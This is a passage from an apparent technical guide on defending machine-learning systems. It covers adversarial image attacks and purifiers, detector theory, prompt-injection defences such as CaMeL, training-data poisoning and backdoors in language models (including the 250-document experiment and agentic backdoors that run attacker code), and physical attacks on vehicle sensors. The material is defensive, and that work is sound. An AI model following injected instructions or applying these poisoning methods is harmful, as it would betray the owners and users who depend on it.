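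*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect the attacker's changes instead of restoring the clean picture. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the protection to randomness, because an attacker cannot predict which noise the system will add. When the attacker did know the noise, the purifiers could not remove the changes. Randomness also protects less if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly until one attempt succeeds.

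Some detectors are second classifiers trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. Others flag an input if the activity inside the network is unusual for the label the network gives. Still others run the network several times with random parts switched off and flag inputs on which the answers disagree.

A service can also compare each upload with recent ones, because an attacker without access to the weights may have to submit hundreds of nearly identical pictures to find one that works. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, suggest looking for such query patterns. This monitoring does nothing against a transfer attack, which needs only one attempt on the real target.

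### Why a blocked gradient looks like robustness

Suppose the owner of the two-input model from the previous section adds a filter that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. The model still multiplies the first input by 2, subtracts the second, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.2), rounding removes any tiny change, so the score stays at 0.4 and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never leaves its starting point, and a tester who uses only this attack will record perfect robustness.

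But a change of 0.16 to each value gives (0.14, 0.36), which the filter rounds to (0.1, 0.4), and the score falls to −0.2. The filter has raised the change needed to flip the answer only from just above 0.133 to just above 0.15. It therefore adds very little robustness, while making the usual test useless.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and described three causes. Operations such as rounding have no useful gradient. Random defences give a different gradient on every run. In very long computations, the gradient can shrink almost to zero or grow extremely large. Diffusion purification is a long, random computation, which makes it especially hard to test.

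A tester therefore has to attack the filter and the model together, as one system. If the filter has no useful gradient, the tester needs a good approximation and should also try attacks that use only the system's outputs. If the filter is random, the tester has to average over many draws. Against a detector, the attack has to aim for the wrong label and a low alarm score at the same time. Besides the sign mentioned in the previous section, where attacks that see only outputs beat those that use the weights, Athalye and colleagues list several indications that a test has missed real weaknesses:

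- An attack with one large step succeeds more often than one with many small steps.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient-based attack does not find.
- A larger limit on the change does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit. It should always succeed then, because the attacker could replace the whole picture.

The last sign would have exposed the rounding filter at once.

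Defences also need adaptive testing against transfer attacks. Fenaux and colleagues found that these attacks work better when the attacker's substitute model matches the target, so a defended substitute works better against a defended target. Benchmarks that used only undefended substitutes underestimated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

### The record from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

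Two of the detectors were trained on examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them. Once the attacker knew about them, every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger than before. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% of an unaware attacker's attacks only by raising false alarms on 40% of ordinary pictures. Smoothing undid 80% of the weaker attacks on digits but gave no protection against an attacker who allowed for it. The best of the ten detectors randomly switched off parts of the network. On CIFAR-10, it forced attackers to make changes about five times as large, though these were still invisible to people.

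A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the stronger one still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

Developers responded by testing more carefully. Almost none of the defences published in 2017 came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they selected. Many developers had tested with an attack that worked against an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Several had also combined their defence with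 adversarial training, and the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences, and they don't rule out that some of the techniques could help. They found that no single attack worked on all thirteen and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive evaluation. A buyer should therefore ask who designed the attacks for this particular product, how long they spent and what they tried.

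### Diffusion purification in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion purification looked like an exception for several years. DiffPure, the best-known version, seemed about as robust as good adversarial training and did not require retraining the classifier. But its original tests only approximated the gradient, because the exact calculation needed too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) then repeated the tests with exact gradients and also tested a purifier built on an energy-based model, which cleans a picture in 1,500 small steps.

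| Purifier and test | Limit per value | Robust accuracy as first published | With exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, smaller classifier | 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, larger classifier | 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.90% | 6.08% |

The ImageNet figures come from 100 pictures, so they could be off by eight or nine percentage points. Du and colleagues trained a slightly different version of the energy-based purifier, but it scored nearly as well as the original under the old kind of test. The choice of test affects scores most on CIFAR-10, where DiffPure scored 86% against an attack using a crude approximation of the gradient, twice its score against one using the exact gradient.

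The best adversarially trained model in the previous section reaches about 75% at the same limit on CIFAR-10. The tests use different attacks and samples, but that doesn't explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. DiffPure is also less accurate on clean pictures, at 89% with one run per picture. Averaging over 50 runs raises this to 93% but takes 50 times as much computation.

Attacks outside the usual limits can do more damage. *TARO* (2026) describes a test that used broad, smooth changes resembling natural variation in a picture. Two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0% robust accuracy, while two newer ones, including the one the paper proposes, did much better. Given the record so far, an owner should wait until someone other than the designers has attacked the newer purifiers before relying on them.

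Such tests take a lot of computing. One attempted attack in *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time. A tester with limited computing power may stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which covers purifiers for the screenshots that web-browsing agents read, continued its attack past the planned end on 20 pages. One purifier lost a further 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and a second lost a further 15. A slow purifier can look robust because few people have the computing power to test it properly, while an attacker needs to succeed on only one picture.

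### What a claim about detection implies

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to classifying the attacked picture correctly than it seems. In the proof, a detector is robust on a picture if it accepts the clean picture with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. A detector that rejects everything is therefore not robust, because it also rejects the clean picture.

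From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that always answers and is robust up to ε/2. Suppose that x is a clean stop sign and the attacker has changed it to x̂, at a distance of at most ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.

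The search always finds a picture, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any picture it accepts there has the label "stop". For the same reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

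This gives buyers a way to check claims about detectors. One detector that Tramèr examined was reported to have a 5% error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, miss up to 19% of attacks up to an ℓ₂ size of 4, and raise false alarms on up to 20% of clean pictures. Even if these failures never overlapped, it would handle at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% of pictures robustly. By the theorem, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at size 2 must then exist, but the best known at the time reached 10%. Of the 14 published detectors in the study, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that researchers had built. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, so the results were probably overstated.

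The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the current CIFAR-10 record, gives a detector with 75% robust accuracy at 16/255. This detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any other picture within 8/255 of it, so it also rejects up to a quarter of clean pictures. A supplier who claims a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 is in effect claiming a classifier with 90% at 8/255, which is about the level that the previous section estimated for people.

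A fast and robust detector could exist even if no equally fast and robust classifier does. The classifier constructed in the proof has to search a space with 3,072 dimensions for a small CIFAR-10 picture, and nobody knows how to do that reliably in a reasonable time. Tramèr considers this gap unlikely to help, a judgement based on the evidence in 2021 rather than the theorem, because a shortage of training data seemed to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation. The theorem also does not cover stickers and other patches, because the usual measure of their size does not obey the rule that lets the proof add the two distances.

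### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that does catch most attacks can still be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that the detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. Among a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. With attack rate p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of real alarms is

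p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Catching every attack would raise this share only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detection rate stays the same, 8.7% of alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 49% are real at 0.01%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is useful for comparing detectors, but operators of services that are rarely attacked should also ask for the detection rate at 0.01%.

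The best threshold depends on the property the owner most needs to protect. A stricter threshold is worthwhile as long as the extra attacks it catches would have cost more than the extra false alarms. The malware scanner from the section on priorities, where integrity comes first, misses 10 altered files a year, and each infection costs €50,000. A detector that caught 95% of these files would save €475,000. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would also flag 100,000 of the company's 10 million files, which would cost €5 million at €50 each. The company breaks even at 9,500 false alarms, or about 0.1% of files. If attackers adapt and the detector catches only 30% of the altered files, the limit drops to 3,000 false alarms. The owner should therefore use the detection rate from an adaptive test to set the threshold.

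For the image service, availability comes first and a wrong label costs only €5. A detector that caught 95% of the 2,000 mislabelled attacks would save €9,500 a year. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would also reject about 365,000 legitimate pictures, so it would be worth using only if each rejection cost less than 3 cents. The service would do better to answer anyway and log the alarm.

In a vehicle, where safety comes first, a missed attack can kill someone, which is a reason to make the detector sensitive. But if the camera takes 30 pictures a second, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 18 false alarms a minute. If the car braked at each one, the detector would be a hazard, so the right threshold depends on what the car does after an alarm.

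### Prompt injection: filters compared with limits on actions

The main integrity problem for deployed AI now concerns text. Language-model agents read web pages, emails and documents, and they can send messages, change files or spend money. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not gradients or access to the model.

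*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the defences into three groups. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in outside text, filter or mark that text before the model reads it, or use ordinary software outside the model to restrict what the agent can do.

#### Learned defences

Training and filtering both depend on a model recognising an attack, and both have failed against adaptive attackers, as image defences did before them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Learned filters were among the failures, and even the most resistant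 one let through a majority of attacks. Many successful injections look like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block ordinary text. In an attack competition, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every case tested, including some where automated attacks had failed.

Other tests found smaller but still large effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open model and found that the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some defences that had seemed among the strongest let through up to 50% of attacks. An adaptive test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so the larger effects that Nasr and colleagues found may reflect greater effort put into their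 attacks.

Researchers disagree about whether combining several detectors is enough. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns, and proposes combining unrelated signals so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. But Nasr and colleagues also got past combined filters. An extra signal can leave an attack harder but still feasible, so the combination itself needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker.

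Defences for agents that read screenshots have had even less testing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive tests of these defences are still limited in scope. For example, the designers of one earlier guard tested it against only a single fixed instruction aimed at the guard.

#### Checks outside the model

Ordinary program code is harder to manipulate with a prompt than a language model is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups that had to keep secrets, made by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code that examined each reply before the user received it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence, but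 only for a narrow task. A program can search a reply for a known secret, but it cannot as easily judge whether a summary is honest.

CaMeL applies the same principle to an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to Julie. One language model reads only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it cannot use tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email the file to a stranger, the second model may repeat the instruction in its summary, but no step in the program sends anything to a stranger.

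The attacker might still corrupt data that a legitimate step uses, such as an address the agent looks up in a document. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against rules the owner has written and allows or refuses the call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended that test to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. Most injections failed even without a defence, so a mediocre filter might also have produced a low figure. CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising the attack,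 which is a better reason to trust it.

That protection failed when one agent passed text to another. In a test with three agents, each running CaMeL, the coordinating agent included text from a database in its request to the agent that sends messages. The receiving agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, including the attacker's part, and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, the attack's success rate fell to 0.0%. An owner who connects several products should check whether each transfer preserves the record of which text is untrusted.

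The separation makes agents less useful because the planning model must write its program without reading the material. It would struggle with a request such as "do whatever the client's email asks", where the outside text is supposed to determine the next step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this loss tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest of the five they tried. CaMeL also does not guarantee that the summary is true. If the attacker writes in the notes that a meeting has moved to Friday, Julie may well read that it has.

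For an agent that can send money or private data, limits on its actions should therefore be the first defence, and a filter the second. CaMeL helps much less with a chatbot that reads outside text but cannot use tools, because an attacker can then only influence the chatbot's answers.

### Where filters and detectors are still useful

Many attackers do not adapt but copy a published method or send the same injection to thousands of agents, and a simple filter can stop many of these attacks. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks as part of a larger defence. Keeping the defence secret may also help a little, because an attacker who does not know about it may choose the wrong kind of substitute model, but the owner's requirements should not rely on secrecy.

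A detector is also more valuable when repeated attempts are difficult or risky for the attacker. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues fooled current commercial models with decade-old image attacks. Their paper, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), points out that even a defence that stops 95% of attempts fails if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts succeed independently, the attacker has an even chance of success after 14 tries and a 95% chance after 59. On a service with free accounts, 59 tries cost almost nothing. If a bank verifies its customers' identities and locks an account after three failures, the attacker has only a 14% chance per account and puts a real identity at risk with each one.

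Even when a single alarm is too unreliable to justify blocking an input, the service can log alarms and count them for each account. Suppose the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and attackers have adapted until it catches only 20% of their pictures. An honest user who uploads 100 pictures sets off one alarm on average, while an attacker who uploads 100 altered pictures sets off 20. If the service reviews every account with at least 10 alarms per 100 pictures, it will find almost all such attackers, and fewer than one honest account in ten million will reach that number by chance.

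In practice, false alarms cluster by account, because somebody with a scratched lens may set off the detector with every picture. A person should therefore review an account before the service closes it. Attackers can also spread their pictures over many accounts or practise on a copy of the model, but the log is still useful in those cases. Once investigators confirm one attack, they can search for similar inputs from other accounts, correct the system's answers, and add the new examples to the next adaptive test.

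## Protecting the training data: general damage and chosen targets

Input filters and detectors don't protect a model that has learned from poisoned data. If a spam filter retrains every week on the mail its users receive, anyone who emails those users can add to its training data. Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model useless to everyone, while others aim to change its answers only on a few chosen inputs. A defence that stops the first kind completely can still miss the second entirely.

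### Two attacks on a spam filter

The clearest example is still an early one. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that learns which words are typical of spam. Suppose the training set has N_S spam and N_H legitimate messages, of which N_S(w) and N_H(w) contain the word w. The word's basic score is

N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

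A score near 0 indicates legitimate mail and a score near 1 indicates spam. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. It classifies messages above 0.9 as spam, those up to 0.15 as legitimate, and the rest as "unsure".

The attacker only has to send messages that the victim will label as spam and train on. In the dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. If "quarterly" appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, its basic spam score is 0. Training on 101 attack messages raises that score to 0.83. The score of a common word that appears in 500 legitimate and 10 spam messages rises only from 0.02 to 0.18. The attack therefore most distorts the scores of the rarer words that mark a message as legitimate.

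In one experiment, 101 attack messages containing words from Usenet discussion groups, about 1% of the training set, made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail together. A limit on the length of training messages would therefore have weakened this version of the attack.

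The focused attack blocks one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that will probably appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages. This figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

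Both attacks block legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues class them as attacks on availability. NIST's taxonomy instead places poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs under integrity. For someone choosing a data filter, the label matters less than how many inputs the attack affects.

### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures what each new message does to the filter:

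1. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. It compares their errors on the 50 test messages.
4. It repeats this five times and rejects the new message if the average harm is too large.

Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. RONI failed against the focused attack because the target message had not arrived yet and its words had little effect on the mail used for testing.

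RONI also trains ten small filters for every message. That is practical for a program that counts words but not for a large neural network, whose owner could instead test whole batches, such as everything from one supplier.

A second defence recalculated the thresholds after each training run. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder during the dictionary attack but marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

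### Why average accuracy misses a chosen target

Suppose bids make up one in 2,000 legitimate messages and the attacker gets all of them blocked. Accuracy on legitimate mail then falls by at most 0.05 percentage points. If accuracy is about 95% and the test set has 10,000 messages, chance typically moves measured accuracy by about 0.2 points. If the test set contains no bids, the measured loss is zero. A backdoor is even harder to find by measuring accuracy, because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger.

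General damage is much easier to see. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance metrics usually reveal it, whereas they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. General damage also shrinks as a filter removes poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a share s was corrupted. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Its relative increase on clean text was roughly

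Δ ≈ C · sᵃ

The constants C and a depended on the model's size and training time. If a is 1, a filter that removes 90% of the poison also removes about 90% of the damage, so even an imperfect filter is useful against this kind of attack.

### The 250-document experiment

For backdoors, the number of poisoned items can matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed this in the largest poisoning experiment up to that time. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (internal weights) from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest got over 20 times as much text as the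 smallest.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 set-ups, for a total of 72.

With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of all four sizes wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the data. Clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and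 gibberish.

This makes filtering much harder. If an attacker plants 2,500 such documents, a filter that catches 90% of them leaves 250, which is enough for the attack to work. To leave fewer than 100 out of 10,000, the filter has to catch more than 99%.

This backdoor violates availability, since the model gives no usable answer when the trigger is present. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on websites so that models fail when they retrieve those pages.

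The result has important limits. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

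### Follow-up experiments in 2026

It was unclear whether an outsider could get 250 documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who post comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates mean that an attack would succeed on about 0.13% of crawled pages, so an attacker who chose among them at random would need about 190,000. An attacker who chose only crawled pages with comments would need about 6,300, provided that those pages accepted the posts. Automated posting could reach that number, although the estimate rests on one public set of filters.

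Teaching a model a harmful action takes far more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the pretraining text for a 4-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model on clean data to operate a computer's command line. For 92.7% of requests containing a file path with a certain company's name, the agent tried to download and run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts.

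With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%. It fell to 1.4% in a single run with the same trigger and 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with fewer documents, so the minimum number it needs is unknown. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%, so these benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning.

Whether clean training removes a backdoor seems to depend on the backdoor and the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, but later reinforcement learning did not reliably reduce it further. Hu and colleagues'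 backdoor hardly weakened between fine-tuning and the end of training. Someone who buys a model and retrains it on clean data therefore cannot assume that any backdoor is gone.

### Controlling origin and removing outliers

Controlling data origin means recording where each item came from, preferring sources that outsiders cannot edit, and limiting how much any one source contributes. It works against both general damage and chosen targets because it does not depend on recognising poisoned items. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These controls leave less data for training, and an owner who buys a finished model has to rely on the supplier's records.

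Outlier removal deletes items that look different from the rest. It suits crude attacks such as the dictionary messages, but a targeted attacker can write poison that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three outlier detectors on poisoned pairs of questions and answers. In most settings, they found none of the poison. The best result was an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison and flagging nothing else.

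*TraceGuard* (2026) looks instead for patterns that many items share, since poisoned items have to push the model in the same direction. It suppressed a range of attacks on collections of captioned images, but adaptive attacks remain a problem. It also removes harmless items from clean collections.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims planted to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting could therefore stop an attack like the 250-document one but let through an attack on integrity.

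### Partition-and-vote training

A certificate can also cover poisoned training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. A fixed calculation on each item, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part it goes into. Adding or removing one item therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

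If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker has added or removed at most

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

items, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Suppose that 141 of 250 models vote "stop" and 100 vote "speed limit". Twenty poisoned items can move at most 20 votes, which leaves 121 against 120. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another.

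The guarantee covered more than 500 added or removed training images for at least half of the test images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It covered 20 on German traffic signs and only nine on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of the training set. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant that gives every model all the training images without their labels covers over 300 label changes on CIFAR-10.

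The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it protects a chosen target as well as it protects average accuracy. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. But it ensures only the answer that clean training would have produced, which may be wrong.

The method suits a small classifier with plentiful training data and few untrusted items. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model would learn from only 200 images, and every answer would require 250 classifications, which strains availability as randomized smoothing does. Splitting a large language model's training text this way would leave too little text to train a model on each part.

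### Small changes across a whole dataset

An attacker may also be able to alter every training image slightly without touching the labels. The added pattern can give the network an easy way to predict the label, so it learns the pattern instead of the image's real content and fails on clean images. Counting poisoned items doesn't help here because every image is poisoned.

Adversarial training fits this case. Let x be the original image and x′ the poisoned one, with no value changed by more than ε. The original then lies within ε of the poisoned image, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in that range:

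J(θ, x, y) ≤ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} J(θ, x′ + δ, y)

Adversarial training on the poisoned images lowers the worst-case loss within a distance ε of them. This also limits the loss on the clean images, provided that the attacker changed each image by no more than ε and the labels are correct. Because the training lowers the average loss, the model may still misclassify a particular image chosen by the attacker.

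In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues tried adversarial training on a related problem. Their program learned to isolate infected machines in a network while an attacker falsified the readings of two machines at each training step. They found the defence promising but left most of the work for later. The inequality gives no protection against a few hundred documents that contain a trigger.

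### Scanning a finished model for triggers

An owner who never saw the training data can still search the model for a backdoor. One type of scan looks for a small pattern that pushes many inputs towards the same answer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these scans generally assume a fixed pattern, while newer triggers may depend on an input's meaning or change from one input to the next.

Another scanner has a language model write freely to see if it reproduces its memorised trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger. Scans therefore suit fixed trigger words, like the one in the 250-document experiment, better than a topic or a tone. A clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

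### What to monitor after retraining

To detect general damage, the owner should test each new version of the model on data that people have checked and outsiders cannot influence. Measuring accuracy, false positives and false negatives for each class is usually enough. The owner should also compare the new version with an old trusted one, not only with the previous one, because an attacker can spread the damage over many small steps.

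To detect attacks on chosen targets, the owner needs a separate list of inputs that the system must not get wrong. For a spam filter, these might be bids, bank notices and mail from courts, and for the malware scanner, known malicious files and altered versions of them. The list cannot cover every target, so the owner should also run the old and new versions of the system on the same recent inputs and group the changed answers by sender or type. Suppose retraining changes 100 of a spam filter's 10,000 answers, and one supplier sent 15 of the 10,000 messages. If the changes were spread at random, about 0.15 of them would fall on that supplier's messages, so 12 would call for an investigation.

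Once the model is in use, warning signs of poisoning include gibberish or abstentions that cluster around one phrase or website. For an agent, the limits on actions that protect against prompt injection also help because, as Hu and colleagues point out, whatever the trigger is, the attacker still needs the command to run. The owner should also keep earlier versions of the model and record the origin of every training item. If an attack is discovered, the service can then return to a clean version while investigators trace the poisoned data and remove everything else from the same source.

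## Protecting safety of perception: from a model's error to a physical hazard

A spam filter does harm as soon as it misclassifies a message. A vehicle's camera system can misread a sign in dozens of frames without affecting how the vehicle moves, but failing to detect a pedestrian for one second can cause a death. The danger of an attack on perception therefore depends on when the errors occur, how long they last and how the rest of the vehicle responds.

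### How an attacker reaches the sensors

An attacker at the roadside can't edit the camera's image file, so the attack has to be part of the scene. Most published attacks are printed, as stickers on a sign, a poster over the whole sign, or a pattern on a T-shirt. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that does not exist.

An attacker could also project patterns of light onto surfaces around a vehicle from a nearby car or a drone. In *SlowPerception* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues found that such patterns created so many phantom objects that perception ran 2.5 seconds late on average. In a simulation in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors produced false returns in lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and these returns looked like an obstacle. The car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about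 a second, and the car behind hit it.

Tests with tiny digital changes are a poor model of such attacks, which alter a few surfaces a lot and cannot touch the sky. The size of those surfaces in the image also changes as the car approaches. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f at 1,000, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide covers 19 pixels at 40 metres and 75 at 10 metres. Attackers therefore optimise a patch p over many random sizes, positions and angles t:

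p̂ = argmax_p E[ P(y | A(x, t, p)) ]

Here A pastes the patch into image x, and y is the answer the attacker wants.

Ma and colleagues recreated two digital latency attacks under physical conditions. These attacks caused only about a tenth of the delay that the projector attack did, and they never changed the behaviour of a simulated car. The projector attack led to collisions or missed stop signs in 97% of simulated cases, but it required full knowledge of the detector.

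### From one detection to the brakes

In a typical driving system, a detector reports the objects in each frame and a tracker links these reports into tracks. A planner then chooses a response to the tracks, and a controller brakes or steers. The tracker guards against brief errors by creating a track only after H consecutive detections and deleting it only after R consecutive misses. The driving software Baidu Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6.

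Suppose a car with these settings approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, and captures 20 frames a second. The tracker keeps the track through one missed frame by predicting where the sign should be. A hiding attack has to cause six misses in a row or, from the start, prevent four detections in a row. It also has to do so at the right distance. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which is 15 metres here if the car brakes hard, at 6 m/s². If the car still has no track of the sign when it is 15 metres away, it will cross the stop line.

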